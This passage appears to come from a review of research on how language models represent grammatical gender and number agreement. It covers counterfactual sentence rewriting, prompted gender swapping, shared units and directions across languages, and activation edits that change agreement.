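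They also trained models on text in which they had swapped only the gendered nouns. The Spanish model then gave the ungrammatical *El ingeniera bueno* a slightly higher probability than the correct *El ingeniero bueno*. With the tree-based method, the correct phrase remained much more probable. Hebrew was the only language in which the tree-based method didn't preserve grammar better than simple swapping. The method also missed more of the necessary changes in Hebrew.

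### Sentence pairs for studying models

In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) used similar rewrites to find out how gender and number affect a model's activations. Their program starts at a noun and applies hand-written rules to the words below it in the tree. It turns *El programador talentoso escribió el código* ("The talented programmer wrote the code") into *La programadora talentosa escribió el código*. The second *el* stays because it depends on *código*. When the program changes a subject's number, it also changes the verb.

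For gender, the researchers changed only nouns for people and other living things, since a noun like *puente* ("bridge") has no feminine version. They treated *padre* ("father") and *madre* ("mother") as two forms of one imaginary word for a parent. The program does not check whether the result makes sense, so a sentence about a woman giving birth to six babies becomes *El hombre dio a luz a 6 bebés* ("The man gave birth to 6 babies"). Such sentences are useful for research because they separate grammatical gender from the topics that usually come with it.

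Even though the program used the tree and explicit rules of Spanish grammar, a native speaker judged only 73 percent of a sample of 100 rewritten sentences to be correct (76 percent for gender and 70 percent for number). These figures count whole sentences, so they are stricter than the word-by-word scores of Zmigrod and colleagues.

Amini and colleagues ran the pairs through BERT, RoBERTa and a Spanish version of GPT-2, all much smaller than the models in most experiments on internal edits. To measure the effect of gender, they subtracted a noun's activation in the feminine sentence from its activation in the masculine one, then averaged the differences over all pairs. Steering vectors often come from unpaired texts instead, so they can also include other differences between texts about men and texts about women.

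In BERT, the gender direction computed from paired sentences differed noticeably from the one computed from unpaired sentences. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.80, compared with 0.96 for grammatical number. A steering vector for gender is therefore more likely than one for number to include unwanted information, at least if researchers make it from unpaired text.

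The effect also varied from word to word. For gender, the average direction for nouns had a similarity of 0.86 to the one for adjectives, but only 0.58 to the one for articles and other determiners. The figures for grammatical number were almost the same. A vector taken from nouns may therefore suit some words in an agreement chain better than others.

Still, a few directions captured much of the effect. The first accounted for nearly 20 percent of the variation caused by gender or number in BERT and RoBERTa, and the first one or two accounted for more than half in GPT-2. In RoBERTa, the researchers hid one word, added the average difference to its activation and compared the model's predictions with those for the properly rewritten sentence. For gender, this closed 86 percent of the gap for determiners and 61 percent for adjectives. They tested one hidden word at a time, so the result doesn't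 show whether several words would change together.

The pairs also exposed a weakness in a common way to measure gender. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a noun's gender from an activation that represents the whole sentence. The classifiers were more than 90 percent accurate on ordinary sentences but only about 60 percent accurate when the test included rewritten ones. They had apparently learned to rely more on context, such as a mention of giving birth, than on grammar. A classifier used to score the results of an internal edit could make the same mistake.

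Some researchers write templates instead of using natural sentences. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026), a study of stereotypes in six models, leaves two blanks in a Spanish sentence about someone who works at a technology company. The model can fill them with *Él* ("he") and *ingeniero* or with *Ella* ("she") and *ingeniera*. If only the job were left blank after *Ella*, the pronoun would already determine the noun's gender. Templates guarantee correct agreement, but Amini and colleagues found that the gender direction they obtained from templates differed considerably from the one they obtained from natural sentences.

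### Where one tree is not enough

A dependency tree records grammatical links but not which words refer to the same person. In *Él es un ingeniero y escritor* ("He is an engineer and a writer"), the method of Zmigrod and colleagues may therefore change *ingeniero* to *ingeniera* but leave *escritor* masculine, since two nouns joined by "and" don't usually need the same gender. Adding links between words for the same person would create loops, and the fast method of finding the best tags would no longer be exact.

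Spanish also lets speakers leave out the subject, so even a coherent edit can make a sentence less clear. In *El médico llamó a su hermana porque estaba cansado* ("The doctor called his sister because he was tired"), no link connects *médico* to *cansado*. If the doctor becomes a woman, the correct agreement is *La médica llamó a su hermana porque estaba cansada*. The masculine *cansado* showed that the doctor was tired, but *cansada* could describe either woman. Keeping the original meaning clear would require adding a word.

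Polish has the same difficulty with verbs, which show gender in the past tense and often have no stated subject. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) asks models to make Polish text gender-inclusive, including by correcting words that agree with an unstated subject. The models must also recognise which masculine nouns to leave alone. *Wujek* ("uncle") refers to a man, while *rodzic* ("parent") is grammatically masculine but applies to either parent.

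Pronouns in later sentences are outside the tree. *GRUFF* tests them in German with short texts about, for example, a female vet, *die Tierärztin*. The text first refers to the vet as *sie* ("she"), and the model later has to choose a pronoun for her again. Models do this almost perfectly if the vet is the only person in the text. Adding a sentence about someone with a different pronoun makes them much less accurate, even though *die Tierärztin* appears again right before the missing pronoun. Of the errors made by Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, 72 percent repeated the other person's pronoun when there was one such sentence, and 84 percent did when there were five. Three human annotators made no mistakes on a sample of 600 texts.

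The test included no chat or reasoning models, which might do better, but it suggests that texts about two people of different genders are a hard case for internal edits. If an unedited model already confuses the two, an edit to one of them could easily affect the other.

### Asking for the change in plain words

For years, researchers have built specialized programs to rewrite gender in text. *GeNRe* (2025) presents one for French and traces the work back to Arabic systems that switch sentences between masculine and feminine. Anyone can now ask a general language model to do this, so an internal edit would be worth using for this purpose only if it did at least as well as a prompt.

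In *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025), Bansal, Joshi and colleagues used GPT-4 to make Spanish and Italian translations match the speaker's gender. They told it to change as few words as possible and to leave the gender of anyone else in the text alone. In one Italian example, the speaker says *ci sono passato* ("I've been through it") and *mi sono sentito bene* ("I felt good"). If the speaker is a woman, *passato* becomes *passata* and *sentito* becomes *sentita*. No noun or pronoun in the sentence shows the speaker's gender, so the model has to infer it from the words that agree with it.

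With ten examples in the prompt and an instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4 used the right gender forms for the speaker 94 percent of the time in Spanish and 93 percent in Italian. Without the instruction to reason, it sometimes changed the other person's gender too, so selectivity depended on the prompt. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models probably do better.

GPT-4's output was good enough to train another system. Bansal and colleagues had GPT-4 process the translations of 2 million recordings, then used the results to adjust a speech translator that had nearly always used masculine forms. For female speakers, the translator's accuracy on gendered Spanish words rose from 10 to 87 percent.

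Smaller models are less dependable, and most experiments with internal edits use them. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to translate English sentences about a person with the person's gender reversed, so that a sentence about a woman would come out masculine in Spanish. A translation failed if it contained even one word that belonged only to the wrong version. This comes close to testing the whole agreement chain, although a translation could also pass by avoiding gendered words.

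The score depended heavily on the model's training. After further training on a million ordinary translation examples, the model followed the instruction in only 17.8 percent of Spanish cases. Mixing in 800 examples of gender instructions raised this to 77.9 percent. The original model scored between the two, at more than 48 percent. But the improvement may not carry over to instructions that are worded differently. In a version trained on instructions about both gender and formality, changing the wording of the training prompts cut the average score for following translation instructions from 67.0 to 33.7.

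No one seems to have published scores for how well current models switch the gender of whole Arabic or Hebrew sentences on request. *YallaMorph* (2026) tests seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on part of the task. The models receive the dictionary form of an Arabic word and a list of grammatical features, and must produce the matching form. This corresponds to the reinflection step of Zmigrod and colleagues, but the models don't have to decide which words to change.

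Removing gender from a sentence often takes more rewriting than switching it. *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian* (Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example *Tutti i senatori sono stati informati* ("All the senators have been informed"), in which every word except *sono* is masculine. The neutral version is *Ogni membro del Senato ha ricevuto l'informazione* ("Every member of the Senate has received the information"). The sentence had to be reworded because Italian has no neutral endings to replace the masculine ones.

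They tested models on 750 Italian sentences, using another model to judge whether each result was neutral. GPT-4.1, also from OpenAI, succeeded on up to 89 percent of them and kept the meaning about as well as human experts. Most open models did much worse, often because they left gendered words unchanged. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Negri and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in translations from English into Spanish, German, Italian and Greek. Models could recognise when neutral wording was appropriate but didn't produce it consistently.

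Piergentili and colleagues also trained six smaller models on more than 160,000 pairs of gendered and neutral sentences. Four of them neutralised more sentences than the best open model had with prompting alone, but also added unrelated content. Models trained only on the pairs closest in meaning mostly avoided this, but they neutralised fewer sentences.

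## Do the agreeing words draw on one shared representation inside the model?

A language model could make the words of *La nueva médica está cansada* agree in two ways. It could represent the doctor's gender in a single internal variable that the noun, the article and both adjectives depend on. Changing that variable would change all four words. Or it could have separate mechanisms for articles, adjectives and pronouns, in which case an edit might change only some of the words and produce *El nueva médica está cansada*.

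Correct output can't show whether agreeing words draw on one shared representation or on separate mechanisms. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (2026), a machine translation study, reports that articles and the profession nouns after them matched in gender 97 to 100 percent of the time. A shared representation would produce that result, but so would separate mechanisms that each work well. To tell the difference, researchers have to examine or change the model's activations. Most of their experiments concern whether verbs are singular or plural, a distinction that even English marks.

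For some nouns, a single gender variable can't be enough. In the Russian sentence *Novyj vrač prišla* ("The new doctor came", said of a woman), the adjective is masculine and the verb is feminine. A model that writes this sentence correctly must represent at least the gender of the noun and the sex of the doctor. One shared variable is therefore plausible only for nouns whose form and meaning call for the same agreement.

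### Teaching a model the gender of a new noun

If a model represents gender as a single variable, learning a noun's gender from its article should also let it choose the right adjective forms. *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning* (Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina, 2024) tested this in French with two small models trained on 80 million words of Wikipedia. One was a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, and the other was an LSTM, an older type that processes text one word at a time.

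Sukumaran and colleagues then invented nouns by averaging the embeddings of two nouns with similar meanings and opposite genders, such as *bague* ("ring", feminine) and *bracelet* (masculine). An embedding is the list of numbers a model stores for each word in its vocabulary. They trained only the model's embeddings on a few sentences in which an article revealed the new noun's gender, such as *j'ai vu la* ("I saw the") followed by the noun. Finally, they checked whether the model gave a higher probability to *vert* or *verte* ("green") after the noun.

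After a single sentence, the LSTM chose the right adjective 96.5 percent of the time for masculine nouns and 82.4 percent for feminine ones. It did slightly better on participles such as *fixé* and *fixée* ("fixed"). The transformer learned more slowly, reaching 98.0 percent for masculine nouns and 88.6 percent for feminine ones after about five sentences. Both models also applied gender learned from adjectives to the relative pronouns *lequel* and *laquelle* ("which"), with about 94 percent accuracy.

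So a small change to a model's weights, made using one kind of target, can affect other kinds, as one would hope from a single-feature edit. But all the targets have to get their gender from the same noun, so a change to the noun's embedding would affect them even if the model used a separate mechanism for each. Sukumaran and colleagues write that the models "may employ different mechanisms for each agreement context". The transformer also changed its embedding for the masculine article *le*, even when *le* appeared in none of the learning sentences, so it stored some of what it learned about the noun with another word.

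Other evidence suggests that models represent the same property differently in different words. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) could read grammatical number almost perfectly from the activations of both nouns and verbs in the small model BERT, but the two kinds of word encoded it along different directions. Amini and colleagues' gender directions also support this view, since they were much more alike for nouns and adjectives than for nouns and articles. A vector that makes a noun plural may therefore have little effect on a verb.

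This doesn't rule out a shared variable, because an activation can encode the result of agreement as well as its cause. Once *cansada* is in the text, its activation will encode that it is feminine, whatever led the model to write it. The model might represent each word's gender along a different direction and still derive those genders from one shared variable.

### Units that respond to agreement

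Another approach is to find the units that matter for each kind of agreement and count how many are the same. In an early multilingual study, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, did this for verbs. They ran a model on pairs such as "The doctor near the cars" and "The doctors near the cars". Then they copied the activation of one unit from the plural run into the singular run and measured how the model's choice of verb changed. If y is the probability of the plural verb divided by that of the singular verb, the unit's effect is

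effect = y(after) / y(before) − 1

As a hypothetical example, a unit that raised y from 0.10 to 0.15 would have an effect of 0.5. The researchers listed the 30 units with the largest effects for each language and sentence structure.

Within English, the lists for different sentence structures shared many units. They shared almost none with the lists for common word pairs such as "coaxial cable", so the units weren't simply responding to words that often occur together. The lists for different languages overlapped much less, even though the languages were mostly close relatives of English. The overlap was small but greater than chance in XGLM, a multilingual model with 564 million parameters, and mostly no greater than chance in multilingual BERT.

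Mueller and colleagues also found that the effects were spread differently across the layers when the verb came right after the subject than when other words stood between them. They couldn't tell whether this meant two mechanisms or one mechanism whose result the model uses in two ways. In the Spanish sentence, *nueva* is next to the noun, while other words separate *cansada* from it. If Spanish adjectives work like English verbs in this respect, and there are two mechanisms, an edit could change one adjective and miss the other.

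Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, directly compared several kinds of agreement using BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other isn't. BLiMP has 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena, which include agreement between determiners and nouns ("this" and "these"), between subjects and verbs, and between anaphors such as "himself" or "themselves" and the words they refer to.

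The researchers ran seven open models, with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, on both sentences of each pair. They recorded how strongly every unit in every layer was active at the last token, ignoring whether its value was positive or negative. They then used a statistical test to rank the units by how reliably their strength differed between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For each phenomenon, they kept the top 1 percent, about 700 to 1,300 units depending on the model. When they split each phenomenon's sentences in half and repeated the search on each half, they found mostly the same units.

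| Two sets of units compared | Share in common |
|---|---|
| Same phenomenon, different sentences | 63–95% |
| Two phenomena of determiner–noun agreement | 69% |
| Two phenomena of subject–verb agreement | 40% |
| Two phenomena of anaphor agreement | 23% |
| Agreement phenomena of different types | 15–23% |
| Agreement and unexpected nouns or verbs | 13% |
| Agreement and other grammatical phenomena | 6–8% |
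| Sets chosen at random | 1% |

Different types of agreement thus share far more units than expected by chance, and two to three times as many as agreement shares with the rest of grammar. Yet roughly four-fifths of the units listed for one type are not listed for another. Even two phenomena that both concern verbs share fewer than half their units.

### What happened when researchers switched the units off

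Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether the units matter by setting them to zero and running the model on sentences they hadn't used in the search. Accuracy was how often the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Removing the top 1 percent of units lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 points for the same number of randomly chosen units.

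The average combines very different results from individual models. Accuracy fell by 20.9 points in Google's Gemma and 12.7 in Mistral, but by only 0.8 in DeepSeek. The result also depends on how many units are removed and what replaces them.

| Share of units changed | Replacement value | Accuracy lost, chosen units | Accuracy lost, random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.3 points | 1.0 point |
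| 1% | Zero | 7.6 points | 1.7 points |
| 1% | Average activation | 7.9 points | 5.8 points |
| 5% | Zero | 15.2 points | 12.7 points |

In the last two rows, most of the loss would have occurred whichever units were changed. For example, changing a random 5 percent of a model's units caused a 12.7-point drop, so the choice of units accounts for only 2.5 of the 15.2 points lost.

These averages also cover all 67 phenomena, not only agreement. Each test removed the units for one phenomenon and measured accuracy on that same phenomenon. The experiment therefore shows that the model uses the units for verb agreement when it predicts verbs. It doesn't show whether removing them would also reduce accuracy on "this" and "these", as it should if the two kinds of agreement depend on one variable. The researchers acknowledge that they would need more experiments of this kind to establish how important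 the shared units are.

### The same test in other languages

Russian is a better test for gender than English because its adjectives and past-tense verbs mark gender. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the search in Russian and Chinese, using only Gemma. In Russian, agreement within the noun phrase (in gender, number and case) was one of the three most coherent groups. Its phenomena shared many more units with one another than with the rest of grammar. In Chinese, the most coherent group was number agreement between anaphors and the words they refer to. Some other kinds of agreement in both languages didn't stand out.

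The lists overlapped less between languages. Agreement phenomena in Russian and English shared 10 percent of their units on average, and those in Chinese and English shared 2.2 percent, barely above chance. The Chinese-English comparison is partly between different phenomena. Chinese has no subject-verb agreement, and the benchmark's agreement phenomena for Chinese include the choice of classifier, a word that stands between a number and a noun and depends on the noun's meaning.

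A larger comparison covered 90 languages but used only subject–verb agreement in number. The overlap between two languages ranged from 72 percent for Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton. Typological distance is a numerical measure of how different two languages are in grammatical structure. Among the 57 languages with complete data on this measure, those with more similar grammar shared more units.

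### Why counts of shared units can mislead

Units that respond to agreement errors don't necessarily store gender or number. Kryvosheieva and colleagues looked for units that differ between correct and incorrect sentences. A unit that registers any mismatch would appear on every list, whichever word caused the mismatch. A unit that is positive for plural and negative for singular could be missed, because it might activate equally strongly in both sentences. The shared units may therefore be more useful for detecting mistakes than for editing the model's representation of a doctor's gender.

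Some of the units shared between types of agreement may respond to unexpected words in general rather than to grammar specifically. As a control, the researchers replaced nouns or verbs in the grammatical sentences with other words of similar length and frequency, which often made the sentences odd but kept them grammatical. The units that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13 percent, close to the lowest overlap between two types of agreement, 15 percent.

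Overlap in units also doesn't necessarily mean a shared representation. Each direction combines many units, so two directions can use the same units without having anything else in common. Suppose a model has two units and represents grammatical number along the direction (1, 1) and gender along (1, −1). Both properties use both units, so the overlap is 100 percent. But the directions are at right angles, so moving an activation along one doesn't change the amount along the other.

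Articles and verbs might also depend on the same direction but have no top-ranked units in common. If the direction is spread evenly over 1,000 units, small accidents in the test sentences would determine which ten ranked highest for each. The search also treats units in different layers as different, even if the model uses the same direction for articles in layer 10 and verbs in layer 25. An overlap of 20 percent is therefore compatible with either one shared variable or several separate ones.

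### Swapping one direction between sentences

Researchers can avoid this problem by changing a direction instead of counting units. Boguraev and colleagues did so in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. They used distributed alignment search, which performs the subspace swap described earlier with just one direction and finds that direction by training. If h comes from "The man near the cabinet", h′ comes from "The men near the cabinet" and v is a direction of length one, the edited activation is

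h̃ = h + (h′·v − h·v)v

At each training step, the program makes the swap, measures the probability the model now gives "are" after "The man near the cabinet", and adjusts v to raise that probability. The model's weights don't change. Boguraev and colleagues trained a separate direction for each language, layer and position in the sentence, using 100 steps of four examples each.

Each direction's score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the swap changed the odds. If "is" was nine times as probable as "are" before the swap and "are" was three times as probable as "is" afterward, the odds changed by a factor of 27, so the score is about 3.3.

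The experiment covered 15 languages and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. It tested subject-verb agreement in number, the choice of pronoun after a name ("Mary lied because she"), and a construction without agreement ("I know what she saw"). Not every language suited every test. Chinese, for example, was left out of the number test because its verbs don't change.

A direction found in one language also worked in others, more strongly than in the control tests. One control was the test described earlier, which used arbitrary words such as "dog" and "give" instead of "is" and "are". In another, the researchers applied a direction trained on one construction to another construction. A number direction, for instance, had much less effect on "he" and "she" than on verbs in other languages. This suggests that edits can be selective, changing number without changing gender.

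A third control replaced "is" and "are" with "has" and "have", which were not in the direction's training examples. A trained direction can depend on accidental features of its examples. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, found that directions from this method worked on familiar vocabulary but failed on new words and sentence patterns, though they studied English questions and relative clauses rather than agreement. In the study by Boguraev and colleagues, the number directions still worked on the new verbs, both within a language and across languages. At least for verbs, the direction represents something more general than a preference for one word.

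The effect was weaker between languages with less similar grammar. In a statistical model of all the language pairs, an increase of one standard deviation in typological distance lowered the score by 0.4 to 0.6 for number and 0.3 to 0.5 for gender, depending on the position in the sentence. Language family predicted the effect less reliably. The amount of training text in each language didn't clearly explain the results either, though the researchers could check this for only one model. Brinkmann and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders, also found features that several languages share.

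Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, had already found a similar number direction in Gemma 2B and traced where it comes from. A single attention head, one of the separate components of a layer's attention, adds it to the activation. Units further along respond to the direction by making the singular or plural verb more probable. Changing the direction flipped the verb's number in both English and Spanish. The researchers found similar behavior in other Gemma models but didn't test other model families or languages.

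*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* extends the result for English to larger models. It analyzes six models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion, and controls whether they produce "is" or "are" by editing the final layer. But by that layer, nearly all the computation for the next word is done, so the edit can switch a verb without changing whatever an article or adjective depends on.

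### Pronouns are not adjectives

These results are good evidence that verbs depend on a shared number variable, but they provide much less evidence about gender. The gender test of Boguraev and colleagues covers only "he" and "she" (and their equivalents) after a name or title, not articles or adjectives. A name such as *María* shows that the person is a woman, whereas *cortina* ("curtain") is feminine only by convention. The test also worked in Japanese, Korean and Chinese, which have no grammatical gender, so the direction may represent whether someone is male or female rather than a grammatical category. The two match in *médica* ("female doctor"), but *víctima* ("victim") is grammatically feminine even when the person is male.

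The sentences in the Russian version have a past-tense verb, *xodil* ("walked") for Ivan and *xodila* for Maria, between the name and the pronoun. The researchers could have trained a direction on the pronoun and checked whether it also changed the verb, but they treated the verb as context and measured only the pronoun.

That kind of test would show most directly whether agreeing words share a representation. For example, one could train a direction to change *el* to *la* and, without further training, measure whether it also changes *cansado* to *cansada*. The swaps to "has" and "have" tested this transfer between two verbs, and the swaps between languages tested it between translations of the same kind of word. None of these experiments tested it between an article and an adjective, or between an adjective and a verb.

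### Attention heads that languages share

The head in Gemma 2B raises the question of whether the same heads also carry agreement in other languages and models. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) examined verb agreement in 29 languages and six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*. Their prompts resembled grammar exercises more than ordinary text. For example, the model had to complete "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he" with "speaks", or complete a similar prompt in Spanish for a Spanish verb.

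In Spanish, *meter* ("to put") becomes *meto* after *yo* ("I") and *metes* after *tú* ("you"). The model divides these into *met* plus *o* and *met* plus *es*, so only the last token differs. The researchers ran the prompt with *tú*, replaced the output of one attention head with its output from the prompt with *yo*, and measured how far the preference moved from *-es* to *-o*. If Δ is the model's score for *-o* minus its score for *-es*, the head's contribution is

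recovery = (Δ after replacement − Δ with *tú*) / (Δ with *yo* − Δ with *tú*)

If the score were 4 for *yo*, −4 for *tú* and −2 after the replacement, the replacement would recover 2 of the 8 points between them, or 25 percent. The researchers repeated this for every head to map where agreement happens, then compared the maps for different languages within the same model.

Among languages whose verbs change with the subject, the average correlation between maps was 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the maps are unrelated. Switching from "I" to singular "you" gave the most similar maps (0.69), and switching from "they" to "we" gave the least similar (0.50). The pattern extended beyond closely related languages, but the correlations varied widely, and some pairs had little in common.

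The heads were less similar across languages when the researchers measured only how much a head raised the score of the correct ending, without comparing that score to the wrong ending's. That measure also includes help with recognizing the verb or the language. Languages therefore share the heads that decide between *-o* and *-es* more than they share the heads that support the word in other ways. With this broader measure, the researchers could also include Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, whose verbs stay the same for every subject. Their maps were much less like those of languages with verb agreement.

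English falls in between, since the verb changes in "she speaks" but not in "I speak" or "you speak". In all six models, the English map looked more like those of languages with full verb agreement when the prompt required the *-s*. The model seems to use the shared heads when a sentence needs agreement, rather than to the same degree in all English sentences. An edit to those heads might therefore have no visible effect in most English sentences but a large one in Spanish.

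The heads that ranked highly in two languages also divided their attention similarly in both among the pronoun, the verb's dictionary form and the rest of the prompt. But the main comparison of maps ignored whether a head helped or hindered the correct ending, so two languages could look similar even if the same head had opposite effects in them. Gidi and colleagues also examined only attention heads, whereas Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that agreement in English depends mainly on units in the MLPs, the networks that process each position separately. The heads may carry the subject's person and number to the verb in much the same way across languages, while the MLPs turn that information into different endings.

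Some of these heads may be used for more than agreement. Kumon and Yanaka found three heads in Pythia 1B, a small English model, that help with sentences such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", where "who" is the object of a verb several words later. Strengthening those heads also improved subject–verb agreement when a distracting noun came between the subject and the verb. Editing a shared head could therefore affect more words than intended, including some unrelated to agreement.

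### Where an edit would reach the whole chain

The experiments suggest that agreeing words share a representation most in the early stages of the model's processing and least near the output, where *la* and *cansada* are different words. A noun's gender or number starts out in one place, and the French experiment shows that a change there can reach several kinds of target. Attention heads then carry the information to the positions where the model uses it, and other units turn it into a particular ending. An edit to the noun should therefore reach more of the agreement chain than an edit just before the output.

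The layer of the edit also matters. Boguraev and colleagues could change the verb by swapping a direction at the subject, but mainly in early layers. By the later layers, the information had moved to the end of the phrase, just before the verb, and the swap worked there instead. In a long sentence, an edit at one layer might be early enough to change one agreeing word but too late to change another.

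A model writes *La* before *médica*, so it must get the article's gender from earlier text, such as the English sentence in a translation, or from whatever it represents about the word it is going to write. Even if the model used entirely separate mechanisms for articles, nouns and adjectives, it could produce a coherent sentence as long as the edit changed the first word and each mechanism took account of the words before it. This is plausible because articles and nouns almost always match in ordinary translations.

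When an edit stays active through the whole sentence, agreement depends on which words the direction affects most. If it affects articles strongly and adjectives weakly, the adjectives may still agree because the model matches them to the article it has already written. Partial sharing is more likely to break agreement if the direction affects adjectives but not articles, since the edit then pushes toward *nueva* after the model has written *El*.

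The model can't always get the verb's gender by copying it from earlier words. In *Novyj vrač prišla*, copying the adjective's gender would produce the masculine *prišel*. To get *prišla*, the edit has to change the model's representation of the person without changing the noun's masculine gender.

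## What happens when number, gender or tense is changed inside a model?

An edit meant to turn *El nuevo médico está cansado* into a sentence about a woman may have to counteract the influence of words the model has already written. If the existing text determines some of the later words and the edit determines others, only part of the agreement chain changes.

### How a partial change could arise

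A small calculation shows when this might happen. It is reasoning with invented numbers, not a finding. For each word that has a masculine and a feminine form, let

score = ln(P(feminine) / P(masculine)) = pull of the text + push of the edit

If the software always picks the more probable form, a positive score produces the feminine one. In the earlier example, the model gave *El* a probability of 80 percent and *La* 15 percent, so the pull on the article is ln(15/80), or about −1.7. If *nuevo* is 99 times as probable as *nueva* after *El*, the pull on the adjective is −4.6, and after *La* it would be +4.6. The last column of the table shows what happens if the text goes on to describe the doctor's brother as happy, where only *contento* is correct.

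| Push on the article | Push on later words | Sentence about the doctor | Her brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | *El nuevo médico está cansado* | *contento* |
| 3 | 3 | *La nueva médica está cansada* | *contento* |
| 6 | 6 | *La nueva médica está cansada* | *contenta* |
| 3 | 0 | *La nueva médica está cansada* | *contento* |
| 1 | 6 | *El nueva médica está cansada* | *contenta* |

In this example, an edit that pushes every word equally never leaves the doctor's agreement chain with mixed genders. A push of 3 is too weak to produce *nueva* after *El*, but it has already changed *El* to *La*, so the preceding text and the edit both make feminine forms more likely. In the fourth row, the edit stops after the article and the rest of the sentence still comes out feminine.

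The words in the chain stop agreeing with each other only in the last row, where the edit affects the article much less than the adjectives. An edit that starts after *El* would have the same result. Uneven effects are plausible because Amini and colleagues found that the gender direction for nouns was much more similar to the one for adjectives than to the one for articles.

The example also suggests that the edit is useful only within a range of strengths. A push between 1.7 and 4.6 changes the doctor but not the brother, and a stronger push changes both. Near the bottom of the range, the result also depends on chance, because software often picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities. A push of 1.7 makes *El* and *La* equally likely. If the software picks *El*, the same push raises the probability of *nueva* from 1 percent to about 5 percent. A weak edit could therefore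 cause occasional mismatches even if it affects all words equally.

### When the text and the edit disagree

In some experiments on English number, the words already in the sentence mostly determine the result, while in others the edit overrides them.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) give an early example of the first in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* They tested the idea that a model stores each fact in a handful of MLP units, and applied the same methods to grammar. In BERT, a small model that fills in missing words, they looked for units that affect the choice between "this", "that", "these" and "those" in sentences such as "Carl cures those horses". One unit stood out for the singular words and another for the plural ones.

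Setting the plural unit to zero made "these" and "those" less probable, along with plural words that the researchers hadn't used in their search, such as "two", "both" and "several". It also made most singular words more probable. Changing one unit thus affected a whole class of words, as a single-feature edit should.

But it also made "scattered" less probable, although English allows this word with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". The probabilities of "any", "all" and "unified" also changed, but by smaller amounts. These words all occur more often with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues concluded that the unit responds not only to the grammatical rule but also to which words tend to appear together.

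The edit rarely changed which word BERT favored. In the test with the largest effect, accuracy fell from 100 to 94.8 percent. In three similar tests, it fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. The effect was probably small because the sentence still contained "horses", which the rest of the model could still use to predict a plural.

They also used ROME, the weight edit described earlier, to change GPT-2 XL's verb after "The authors near the taxi drivers" from "are" to "is". The edited model also wrote "is" after "The authors near the dancers", but it kept "are" after "The pilots near the dancers". The edit had linked "authors" to "is" without making the noun singular, so the subject and verb no longer agreed.

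*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* reports an edit that overrides the text by reversing the number direction in six models just before they predict a verb. Without the edit, the models favored plural verbs more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one in 81 to 93 percent of comparisons. With the edit, they did so in 2 to 9 percent. After "The key next to the cabinets", for instance, the probability of "is" fell from 51 percent to 1 percent and that of "are" rose from 6 to 75 percent, a push of about 6.5 on the logarithmic scale used above.

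The researchers also applied the edit while the models wrote longer texts. Wherever a choice between singular and plural seemed likely, a program made a small trial edit, measured how far the model's preference moved, and scaled the edit so that the preference just reversed. Given the opening of a sentence from the US Declaration of Independence, GPT-2 Medium wrote that "all men is created equal" and that "they is endowed by their Creator". The subjects stayed plural, and only the verbs changed. Llama 3.1 8B wrote "artificial intelligence have" and later "we has", so the edit also affected a verb that the researchers hadn't used to find the direction.

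This edit is designed to cause mismatches, because it reverses whichever form the model would have chosen. An ordinary edit toward the plural would push the subject and the verb the same way. But the experiment shows that a strong edit late in the network can make the verb wrong even when the subject is correct. A similar edit to gender in Spanish might change only the final adjective and produce *La nueva médica está cansado*.

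### Model features for grammar in 23 languages

The closest evidence on edits meant to produce a correct sentence comes from translation. Brinkmann and colleagues first looked for model features that respond to the same grammatical feature in many languages, then changed gender, number and tense while a model translated between languages.

The researchers studied Llama 3 8B, whose training text was more than 90 percent English, and Aya 23 8B, which was designed for 23 languages. For each model, they trained a sparse autoencoder on middle-layer activations from 250 million tokens of mostly English text. They also trained classifiers to recognize grammatical properties, such as masculine gender or past tense, in sentences from the same 23 languages. Each classifier handled one property in one language and took as input the sum of the activations at all the tokens in a sentence.

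The researchers then estimated how much each model feature contributed to a classifier's answer. They multiplied two quantities: how much the answer would change if the feature changed slightly, and how much the feature differed between two inputs. For greater accuracy, they averaged the first quantity over several intermediate points. They kept the 32 most influential features for each classifier and compared the lists across languages.

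The lists of most influential features for two languages overlapped by up to half. Overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, so two lists of 32 with 21 features in common overlap by 49 percent (21 of 43). One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with gender. Features for properties found in many languages, such as number, overlapped more than those for rarer properties. Llama and Aya gave similar results, even though Llama was trained on far less text in languages other than English.

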